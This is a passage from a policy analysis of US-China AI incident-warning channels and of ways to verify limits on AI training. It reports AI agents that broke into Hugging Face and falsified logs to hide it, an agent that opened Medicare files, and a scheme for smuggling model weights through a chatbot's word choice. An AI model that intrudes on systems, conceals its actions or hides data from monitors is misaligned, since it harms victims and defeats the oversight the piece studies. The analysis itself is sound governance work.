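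Bessent pushed for the November rule on remote access to chips and then flew to Shenzhen to negotiate about safety. This is good evidence that a government can withhold technology from a rival and exchange warnings with it at the same time. But trade negotiators are running the safety talks, so a quarrel over tariffs could easily interrupt them.

### What a working channel needs

The most developed public design comes from *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a September 2026 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, by Godek and Elmgren. It proposes a permanent body through which the two governments would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange routine information about risks, incidents and domestic rules, set up procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents together afterwards. A coordinating group would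 oversee subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The governments would introduce these parts in phases. Existing military channels would handle incidents involving military AI in the physical world.

This does much more than a telephone line would. Two officials who have never agreed on what counts as an incident will waste the first hours of an emergency arguing about it. The joint review afterwards lets the receiver ask questions, which a single message does not. It also gives each side a reason to send accurate warnings, because the sender of a false one would have to defend it under questioning a few weeks later.

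The table shows how much of such a channel each country already has.

| Piece | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | A California law defines the gravest AI incidents | Cybersecurity rules grade incidents by severity |
| Threshold for warning the other country | None announced | None announced |
| Companies' duty to report | Some states only | Strong for cyber attacks, less clear for misbehaving AI |
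| Named staff | Model testers at CAISI, but no announced duty office | A national cyber emergency team, but no announced duty office |
| Reply procedure | None announced | None announced |
| Protection of the other side's reports | General secrecy rules | General secrecy rules |

The most serious gap on the American side is in what companies must report. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. It probably does not cover an AI agent that breaks into a foreign computer and only reads what it finds. Any report would also go to the state government, though the federal government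 would have to warn China.

China has stricter deadlines. Since November 2025, its network operators have had to report larger cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour for critical infrastructure. But the rules seem meant for operators whose own networks are harmed, so they may not apply to an AI company whose agent attacked someone else's network abroad. Beijing could close this gap by instructing a few dozen companies, whereas Washington would probably need a new federal law, or voluntary promises that it could not enforce.

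Companies in both countries also need some protection from their own governments, because orders like the one that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June discourage reporting. Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem by promising not to punish pilots who promptly report their own honest mistakes. A similar promise could make AI companies more willing to report, though it would anger people who want the companies held to account.

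Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. These staff should be permanent, because after Geneva an election ended a channel that depended on a few senior posts. A message about network addresses and software versions should also go to someone who can act on it at any hour, rather than to Bessent or He.

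A reply procedure could be short. The receiver would immediately confirm that the message had arrived, then report whether it could see the effects described, ask for whatever it needed to stop the damage, and confirm when the incident was over. It would never have to accept the sender's explanation. Both sides would promise to keep warnings confidential, to use them only for defence, and not to sanction a company for what its government had reported. These promises require less good faith than most restrictions on use, because a warning contains few details useful for training a model.

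### Choosing a threshold

Two real incidents and one hypothetical one can be used to test where the threshold should be. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. On 18 June, another OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days later. The hypothetical incident, from Chan, is an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital.

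Neither real incident was between the United States and China, so the table uses hypothetical versions in which an American agent did the same things to a Chinese platform, a Chinese government health portal and a Chinese hospital.

| Possible threshold | Model-sharing platform | Health files | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Any unauthorised access by an autonomous agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
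| Entry into a government or critical system | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

Chan told VOA that he expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. This is probably the easiest threshold for them to agree on, but it would miss the two kinds of incident that have actually happened. It would also work badly as an early warning, since an intruder in a hospital's network does no harm until the machines stop. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. That covers all three cases, but it may also cover thousands of trivial ones. An agent that guesses a web address and reaches a page meant to be private has arguably gained unauthorised access. If every such event produced a warning, the duty officers would soon stop reading the warnings carefully.

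A threshold based on the type of system breached is a better compromise. The other side is most likely to mistake an incident for an attack if an AI enters a government network, a hospital or a power company, whether or not it does any damage. But this rule would leave out the break-in at the platform, which was in some ways the most alarming of the three because so many agents took part and they falsified logs to hide it. The governments could cover such cases by also requiring a warning when the developer has lost control of the AI or the AI has tried to conceal what it did. Lesser incidents could wait for the routine exchange that Godek and Elmgren recommend.

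Triolo's wording covers access in "either country", so Washington would also have had to tell Beijing about the real Hugging Face attack, although the developer and the victim were both American companies. A warning could have helped Chinese developers, who publish their models on the platform and could have checked their files. But an American president would find it hard to explain why China had to be told about a crime committed in the United States against an American company. A rule that requires warnings only about effects in the other country is more likely to last.

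The order of events in July also suggests that warnings are not enough. The agents attacked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on the 16th. OpenAI concluded only on the 20th that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the victim had been Chinese, Beijing would have known about the attack for at least four days before anyone in Washington could have admitted to it. A channel used only for warnings would have gone unused during that time, so it should also allow each side to ask questions. A Chinese official could send the times of the intrusion and the addresses it came from, and an American official could ask the few companies capable of running such agents to check their records.

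The main problem in the Medicare case was delay. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the news to Canberra by 21 June if it had run from when the agent opened the files. But such deadlines usually run from when the company discovers the problem, which favours a company that does not look very hard. A reporting rule therefore needs a second rule requiring developers to keep and regularly review records of what their agents do outside the laboratory. As an American ally, Australia could treat the long silence as a lapse. If Chinese investigators had found the intruder themselves in July and heard nothing until September, they would have had good reason to think it was spying for the US government.

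The hospital case passes every test, but it is harder to decide who must send the warning. If a US company runs the agent on its own servers, Washington must send it. But suppose criminals in a third country download a Chinese open-weight model and use it to attack an American hospital. The developer cannot see who is running the copies, so Beijing would have nothing to report. Washington could still use the channel to ask for help, because Chinese engineers know the model well and might be able to suggest how to stop the attack. Such a request would need separate rules from those for warnings.

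Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the leaders of both countries should quickly learn of an AI incident that affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Technical staff could still work out the details.

### When a warning calms a rival

A warning is supposed to stop the receiver from mistaking an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, writes that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. He thinks a hotline could be "a step in the right direction" because it would help the two sides communicate in such cases.

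Some invented numbers show how much a warning could reassure the receiver. Suppose that Chinese investigators find an American agent in a power company's network and think at first that there is a 70 per cent chance it got there by accident. Let *a* be the chance that Washington would have sent a warning by then if it was an accident, and *b* the chance that it would have sent one if it was a deliberate attack. After a warning, the chance that it was an accident becomes

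0.7*a* / (0.7*a* + 0.3*b*).

After silence, the same formula applies with 1 − *a* in place of *a* and 1 − *b* in place of *b*.

| Warns after an accident (*a*) | Warns during an attack (*b*) | Chance of an accident, after a warning | Chance of an accident, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 90% | 37% |
| 30% | 20% | 78% | 67% |
| 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |

In the last row an attacker is as likely to send a warning as an innocent government, so warnings don't change the rival's judgment, as with the promises of restraint in Aumann's argument. In the first row warnings are very reassuring, but silence becomes much more incriminating. If an American company failed to tell Washington about its runaway agent, Washington would have nothing to send, and Beijing would mistake an honest failure for guilt. The second row describes a country whose companies report badly. Its warnings reassure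 the rival a little, and its silence does little harm because nobody expects to hear from it. It would therefore be a mistake to advertise the channel as reliable before companies have a duty to report.

The value of *b* depends largely on timing. A government that attacks deliberately loses the benefit of surprise if it warns the victim before the victim notices. Once the victim has noticed, the attacker loses nothing by claiming that the intruder escaped by accident, so a late warning can serve as an alibi. An early warning is more credible, especially if it includes the means to stop the intruder, such as the addresses it uses and the accounts it has taken over. Few attackers would willingly share this information, but the sender gives up very little by sharing it after a real accident.

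Even an early warning can be deceptive. A government could report one intruder to distract attention from another, or pass off a spying operation as a laboratory accident once it had copied what it wanted. The joint review afterwards would offer some protection, since the victim could compare the sender's account with its own logs. Those logs are the only evidence the victim can check without trusting anybody, and they make an incident easier to verify than most claims about AI. But they would not show whether someone had ordered the intrusion.

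The sender's main worry is what the warning reveals. Washington would be admitting that an American laboratory has lost control of a system, and disclosing something about what that system can do. If an agent got into a well-defended network, Beijing would learn that an American model has that skill. The victim needs to know at once about the hole in its own defences, but not how the agent got out of the laboratory. The sender can withhold that detail at least until the laboratory has repaired the fault, because a spy could use the same route to get in. The warning could also leave out the model's name, its design and the purpose of the test.

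A series of warnings would reveal more than any single one. If the United States sent 20 in a year and China sent two, Chinese officials might conclude that American AI agents were more widely used, or that American companies were careless. American critics could complain that their country was admitting to ten times as many incidents as China. Both countries would have the same duty to report, but that would be a hard argument to make to the public.

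Warnings need less reciprocity than most of the exchanges that could follow them. If an American AI agent is loose in a Chinese power network, Washington has an urgent reason to tell Beijing, whatever Beijing has told Washington before, because Beijing may otherwise retaliate. The United States could therefore start sending warnings now, without an agreement. Agreed limits would help by ensuring that the receiver knows what a warning means and has promised not to misuse it. The claim that rivals must *first* agree on matching limits is too strong for warnings, although it is easier to defend for routine reports and joint reviews.

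### The hotline, the navies and the unanswered calls

On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a letter from Khrushchev took almost 12 hours to reach Washington in full. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following June, and it opened in August 1963. It was a teleprinter line, because written messages are harder to mistranslate than speech and give leaders time to think. Operators exchanged test messages every hour, so each side knew the other end was working. They encrypted messages with commercial Norwegian machines, which meant neither country had to show the other its secret equipment.

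The link soon carried the kind of warning an AI channel would carry. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the ship and used the link to tell Moscow that they were going only to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have concluded that the United States was joining the war. The message arrived quickly, and Soviet ships in the Mediterranean could see whether the aircraft did anything else. A warning about an AI agent would be less convincing, because the receiver can see where the agent has been but not what its owner wanted.

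The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with smaller and more frequent dangers. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, sometimes pointing their guns or colliding. The agreement banned simulated attacks, introduced signals for ships to announce what they were about to do, and had the two navies meet every year to review incidents. The Soviets had wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the Americans refused, so the agreement described dangerous behaviour without specifying a distance. Serious incidents became rarer but did not stop. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. It helped that naval officers ran them with little publicity, and that each navy could see for itself whether the other was following the rules.

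The US-Chinese version has a worse record. The two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998, which set up regular talks on safety at sea but contained no rules of behaviour like those of 1972. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. American officials spent hours trying to reach Chinese counterparts, who did not answer. The maritime talks played no part in ending the crisis, although the two sides discussed the collision at a special meeting that September.

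Later channels had the same problem. The two defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008. Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that when Americans used such hotlines, they had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China declined a request from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, for a call with his Chinese counterpart. China also suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024.

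Godek and Elmgren model their proposal on these maritime talks. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if they meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and both get some practical or strategic value from it. The survival of the maritime talks for more than 25 years, through several bad quarrels, supports their argument for routine meetings. There is much less reason for optimism about emergencies, when China has tended to treat answering the phone as a favour it can withhold.

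The reasons for this may not apply to AI. American ships and planes patrol close to China's coast, and Beijing wants them to leave rather than operate there more safely. Chinese officials have compared crisis channels to giving a seat belt to a speeding driver. The two countries' positions are more alike on the internet, where either one's AI agents can reach the other's hospitals in seconds. But the seat-belt argument could return, because American companies run many of the most capable agents, and someone in Beijing may ask why China should make it safer for those companies to keep taking risks.

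A Chinese officer who picks up the phone during a crisis may also stay silent for lack of authority to say anything until the leadership has decided what happened. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a few replies that need no political approval, such as "received" and "we are checking". They could also test the AI channel every day, as the operators of the 1963 link did every hour. An unanswered test would reveal a fault, or a change of mind about using the channel, before anyone had an emergency to report.

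## Checking a rival's claims without seeing its models

A promise to limit AI training is harder to check than an account of a break-in, which the victim can compare with its own logs. Nearly all the evidence is inside the data centres of the country that made the promise, alongside the secrets it wants to protect. The fourth premise therefore requires a way to check the promise without exposing those secrets.

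Engineers have plausible ways to check how much computing a known data centre has done, and for what. They are much less able to rule out undeclared data centres. Most of the methods that would protect secrets well are still designs or small prototypes.

### What each side would declare

Inspectors need a claim to compare with the evidence. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose that companies with large clusters of AI chips confidentially declare which clusters they own and what they use them for. Like the missile totals in SALT II, these declarations would give both sides a baseline. A list of sites and chip numbers is fairly easy to hand over, but a record of use is much more sensitive because it has to cover the weights, data and code behind each large training run.

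Developers could give rivals hashes of their models instead of the models themselves. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash, but changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. A developer that has shared a model's hash therefore cannot later substitute another model without the rival noticing.

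A country could still cheat by lying about what a declared cluster did, or by truthfully declaring a forbidden training run and hoping nobody noticed. It could also leave some of a known cluster's work out of its records, or keep a whole cluster secret. Baker and colleagues point out that a sensible cheater would choose whichever method was hardest to detect, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check.

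Negotiators would also have to decide how large a training run must be before the rules apply. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which limit training compute. The strictest would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the two loosest would ban those above 10²⁷. By Epoch AI's estimates, the strictest limit would have ruled out both GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B, and the loosest would have allowed both. A lower limit would cover more of the dangerous models but would also subject many more companies and buildings to inspection.

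### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

AI chips are easier to track than algorithms because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. China would also have to admit inspectors to its own plants, including those of SMIC, which makes processors for Huawei.

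Inspectors could count the chips at the data centre and install sealed cameras to check that nobody moved them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think such inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed access. A count shows where the declared chips are, but not what they are being used for. It also gives the rival a list of targets, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

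A rival could also check a chip's location remotely. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives a chip's answer within four milliseconds of sending a request, the chip must be within 400 kilometres. Delaying the answer can only make the chip seem farther away. But the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer from Singapore while the chip was elsewhere.

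*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends developing such checks for export controls first, which would show whether they were good enough for a later treaty. This makes technical sense, but it could make the checks less acceptable to Beijing, because a device first used to deny China chips would be hard to present later as neutral. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed compulsory location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors.

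Undeclared sites are the biggest weakness of such checks. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the facilities for only 15 per cent. They think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Smaller ones look like ordinary commercial buildings, and a determined state might be able to hide 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

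### Checking what a known data centre did

The table summarises the main methods. The "host" is the country under inspection.

| Method | What it can show | What it exposes | How a cheat could defeat it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and site visits | Where the declared chips are | Locations and size of the programme | Keep some chips off the register | Could start now, with access |
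| Power meters and other sensors | Roughly how much work the chips did | How busy the site is | Disguise hidden work as inefficiency | Simple sensors exist, but the analysis needs research |
| Network monitoring | Whether traffic matches the declared work | Only hashes, if the equipment is secure | Hide results in ordinary traffic | Designs and simulations |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared work gave the declared result | A pass or fail, if the facility is secure | Build false records that pass the test | Needs a facility both sides trust |
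| Security features in chips | What code and data a chip used | Very little, if the chip is secure | Break the chip's security | On sale, but probably too weak to stop a state |
| Staff reports and interviews | Any violation the staff know about | Whatever else the staff reveal | Use a small, loyal team | Could start soon |

Re-running samples is the most direct test of a training record. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. It would give the inspectors a hash of each checkpoint and of the data used between checkpoints. The inspectors would then choose a stretch of training at random. The developer would bring the checkpoint from the start of that stretch, the data and the code to a shared facility, where computers would repeat the stretch and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Because the developer would hand over the hashes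 before knowing which stretch the inspectors would choose, it could not alter the record to fit.

The shared facility has to satisfy two governments that distrust each other. In the arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting side supplies and guards the computers, while the host controls the space around them, blocks radio signals and screens everyone who leaves. Only a short result leaves the facility. If each check produced just a pass or a fail, 300 checks would reveal at most 300 bits, whereas the weights of Qwen3-235B take up 470 gigabytes. Nobody has yet built a facility of this kind that Washington and Beijing would both trust.

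Repeated calculations also may not match exactly, because computers round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order. Inspectors therefore have to accept small differences, which a cheat might exploit. This problem is becoming easier to solve. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that makes a large model's calculations exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). Inspectors of either country's data centres could use this software.

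Even an accurate record may be incomplete, so inspectors also need power meters. If a cluster used more electricity than its declared work required, or took much longer than it should have, the host might be hiding other work. Meters reveal little sensitive information, but they are imprecise. Another approach is to make forbidden training impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. Each group could still run a model that answers customers' questions, but it could not share data with other groups quickly enough to help train a large model efficiently. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

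Large projects also have many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. A formal reporting programme could arrange regular private meetings between inspectors and staff, and reward anyone who revealed a violation. But an engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret training run might face prosecution for revealing state secrets, so both countries would have to change their laws to protect such reports. The programme will become less effective if AI does more of the engineering and fewer people need to know about each project.

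Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the methods they examined need years of research, but that physical access can often replace missing technology. The two governments could therefore check some promises soon if they let inspectors see a lot, but the equipment for checking promises while revealing much less is not ready.

### A cluster of 100,000 chips

Suppose a country declares a cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the top speed of an H100. In practice, they run at 40 per cent of that speed. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, they perform

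100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

A secret training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy the whole cluster for about 29 days. To hide it, the country would have to fill nearly a third of its records for the period with made-up work.

Inspectors could look for the invented records by choosing some at random and re-running them. If a share *f* of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record in *k* checks is

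1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If 1 per cent of records are false, checking 300 at random gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed does not depend on the total number of records, so a larger cluster does not need more.

| False records | Computing hidden in 90 days | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 10²⁶ | 8 |
| 1% | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 299 |
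| 0.1% | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2,995 |

Eight random checks are enough to expose the large secret run. A country that falsified only 1 per cent of its records would gain less computing in 90 days than Epoch AI estimates was used to train Qwen3-235B, and would need about eight years to accumulate 10²⁶ operations. So random checks work well for a rule about very large training runs.

The calculation assumes that the host cannot predict or influence which records the inspectors choose. The two sides could ensure this by each secretly fixing a random number, then revealing both and combining them to choose the records. The calculation also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If checks caught only half of the false records examined, and 1 per cent of all records were false, 300 checks would have about a 78 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the host could fake records that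 always passed, more checks would not help.

If rounding errors or broken equipment caused 1 per cent of true records not to match, an innocent country would have a 95 per cent chance of failing at least one of 300 checks. The governments would therefore have to agree in advance how many failures should lead to a closer inspection and how many should count as a violation.

The host could also understate how efficiently its chips work. If it declared that they ran at 40 per cent of their top speed when they ran at 50, they could do all the declared work and another 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. Every record of the declared work would be true, so re-running samples would find nothing wrong. Detecting the extra work would depend on power meters and a good estimate of how fast the declared work should have gone.

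Most importantly, the inspectors can only choose from records that exist, and a hidden site has none, so even a careful check of the declared cluster would tell them nothing about the hidden one. A hidden site with 10,000 similar chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days, or in about 29 days with 100,000 chips. A satellite might miss the smaller site if the host took care to conceal it.

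### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. Suppose a woman wants to show a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is which. He hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he can be almost certain that the colours differ, but he still does not know the colour of either ball.

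The secret in an AI model is its weights. In the method of *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, similar to a hash, and claims that the model achieves a certain score on text an auditor has chosen. The developer then produces a mathematical proof of the claim. Checking the proof is much faster than repeating the computation, and the auditor learns nothing about the weights except that the claim is true.

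*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that can prove a particular model produced an output, or that a developer carried out each step of training as it claimed. The difficulty is the computing time these proofs require. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. A model produces about one token per pass, so proving a 500-token answer would take up to five days. Newer systems avoid much of the repetition by proving the whole answer at once.

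Proving how a model was trained is harder still. Another 2024 system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image model with 10 million weights. Frontier models have hundreds of billions of weights or more and train for many thousands of steps. Developers of proof systems therefore often start with fine-tuning, a short period of extra training that can leave most of the weights unchanged. A proof of the final score, as in *zkLLMPoT*, is much more practical because the computation it requires does not depend on how long the training took.

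But a final score would do little to prove restraint. A government that wanted its rival to think its models were weak could submit an old model. The proof would be valid, and the best model would remain secret. Such proofs are more useful to a government that wants to show how capable its models are, since it cannot prove a high score without a model that achieves it.

### Secure enclaves and network taps

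A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to read. To test a model, the developer and the inspectors would first examine the testing program together. The developer would then encrypt the model's weights and the inspectors would encrypt their questions, so that only the approved program could unlock either. The enclave would run the test and sign the result. Unlike zero-knowledge proofs, enclaves can run large models at close to normal speed, and Nvidia and Huawei have both developed versions for AI chips. The UK AISI has tried this approach in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

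That pilot involved partners who had little reason to attack each other's equipment. Baker and colleagues note that researchers found 55 weaknesses in this kind of security technology from Intel and AMD in 2024 alone. In October 2025, American academics published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD enclaves. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a country hosting an inspection would always have. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. Four million H100s at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion.

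China and the United States also have little reason to trust each other's chips to guard their secrets. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a system that doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. It monitors the cables between a data centre and the outside world. A device on each cable computes hashes of the data that passes through and sends only those hashes to the inspectors. A simple optical splitter gives the host a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the host can check that no secrets leave with the hashes. The host keeps the original data, and the inspectors can later ask it to bring any piece to a secure facility and show that it came from declared work.

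This would make it harder to get a finished model out of the data centre, though it would not prevent a secret training run inside. The main remaining danger is that the host could hide the model's weights in ordinary answers to customers. A chatbot's answer can be worded in different ways, and its owner could use the choice of words as a code. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, even with good checks on the answers, about a tenth of a bit could escape with each token. A busy cluster of 200,000 chips could then leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out the weights of Qwen3-235B in about 26 hours.

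Exactly repeatable calculations would remove much of this freedom, because inspectors could notice any word the model should not have chosen. The team has tested parts of the design in a simulation but has not built the device. It expects a demonstration to take a small group of engineers a few months, which would cost very little compared with a large data centre.

### The nuclear test experiment of 1988

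The United States and the Soviet Union once faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified it by the mid-1980s. The Reagan administration said it could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough from abroad. American seismic estimates were uncertain by about a factor of two (Lamb 1988, *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*), so a 150-kiloton explosion might be measured as anything from 75 to 300 kilotons.

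Washington wanted to use CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and send electrical pulses along it. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the pulses show how quickly it shortens. A larger explosion crushes it faster. The US government expected this to reduce the uncertainty about the size of explosions at Soviet sites to a factor of 1.3. Moscow preferred seismic measurements, which required fewer foreigners at its test site. Lamb notes that these could become equally accurate once experts had calibrated them for the local rock.

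The two governments decided to try both methods. At the Moscow summit in 1988 they signed an agreement for a Joint Verification Experiment, which was 105 pages long with its annex. Each country would explode a bomb at its own test site while the other took measurements. The visitors could place cables in the bomb's shaft and in a second hole nearby, and each side could use readings from five of the other's seismic stations. In June each side also gave the other data on five of its past tests, including estimates of their size. By then 34 American technicians were working at the Soviet site, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*.

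The design of the bombs stayed secret. An explosion's electromagnetic pulse would have revealed a good deal about how the bomb worked, and the cables could pick it up, so the Americans had designed the CORRTEX recorders not to measure it. They could insist that Soviet equipment at the Nevada site have the same limitation. Analysing radioactive debris might have given a good estimate of the bomb's power, but it could also have revealed details of the design, and experts did not usually consider it for treaty monitoring.

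Secrecy made the experiment less conclusive. Soviet officials had first proposed that each country supply the bomb for the other's site. The visitors would then have known from the design roughly how large the explosion should be, and could have checked their measurements against that figure. The final agreement dropped this idea, so neither team had an independent figure for the other's bomb, and both agreed to treat the reading from the cable in the bomb's own shaft as correct. An AI experiment would have the same problem if inspectors could compare a developer's records only with other information from the developer.

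The tests took place in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. In a statement that day, the US government claimed that the tests had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). It was not a neutral judge, since it had promoted the method for years. But negotiators later agreed on new rules that allowed on-site cable measurements for tests above 50 kilotons, and the treaty came into force in December 1990.

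*Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, credits the scientists' work at the two sites with making ratification possible. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought the contact with American physicists mattered more than the measuring techniques. The political thaw under Mikhail Gorbachev also helped, and it is hard to know whether the experiment would have succeeded, or even taken place, without it.

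The United States and China could try something similar with AI before they negotiated any limit on it. Each country could train a small model on public data in one of its own data centres while visitors from the other measured power use, monitored the network and re-ran samples. On some days, the host could secretly add a second training run to see whether the visitors noticed. This would test the instruments without exposing a frontier model and give engineers from the two countries a reason to work together.

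CORRTEX worked only if the visitors knew where and when the explosion would happen, so it could not detect a secret test elsewhere. For that, the two countries relied on seismometers, which can pick up a large explosion thousands of kilometres away, but a secret training run produces no such signal.

### Capability, safety and intention

The 1974 treaty limited the size of explosions, and the cables measured exactly that. Training compute is a less direct measure of what worries governments about AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that AI progress also depends on data and algorithms. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a permitted run of 10²⁶ operations three years from now would achieve as much as a run of 8 × 10²⁶ today. Inspectors could confirm that both countries had kept to the limit even as their models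 became far more dangerous.

The governments could lower the limit as algorithms improved, but more sites could then break it, including some too small for satellites to find. They could also restrict research on algorithms, but much of that work happens in ordinary offices and is harder to monitor than a large cluster of chips.

Growing stocks of chips create a related problem for an agreement to pause development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower. As each country's total computing power grows, a country that secretly resumes work can reach the old frontier sooner, which leaves its rival less time to respond. Cooperation lasts only while each country gains at least as much from the agreement as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs. In this model, cheaper monitoring can extend the pause but does not remove its time limit.

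Testing a model inside a secure enclave could measure its capability more directly. Hashes could show that the tested model was the one the developer later released. Secure equipment can also prevent the developer from faking the result, but a low score may still only mean that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing is still at an early stage.

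The same is true of safety. Inspectors could at most confirm that a developer had taken the precautions it claimed, such as running an agreed set of safety tests or having a filter for dangerous requests that worked on a particular day. They could not confirm that a model would remain under control in situations nobody had tested, because the developer does not know this either.

Power meters and hashes cannot show what a government intends to do next. Accepting them despite the burden would signal restraint, but the strength of that signal would depend on how reliably inspectors could find undeclared sites, because a government with a hidden data centre could welcome inspectors to all its others.

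## Managing the risk without an exchange

The United States does not need China's permission to photograph a Chinese data centre or to test a model that a Chinese company has published. The claim's fifth premise is that measures like these cannot manage the shared risks well enough. Such measures have serious supporters, some of whom reject negotiated limits on AI altogether.

### Satellites, contracts and spies

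A government that relies on its own satellites and spies does not have to trust what its rival declares, and it can look for things the rival would never declare, such as a secret training run. Public records also help. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites a Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents, which found at least 11 organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University used 343 contracts for AI equipment to estimate that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

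Satellites and contracts don't show what an unreleased model can do, but espionage might, because laboratories keep their code, plans and test results on networks that thousands of employees use. However, an intruder who can read a laboratory's safety tests may also be able to steal its weights or corrupt its training. A satellite could photograph a missile silo without threatening it, but a laboratory that finds a spy in its network has to assume theft or sabotage.

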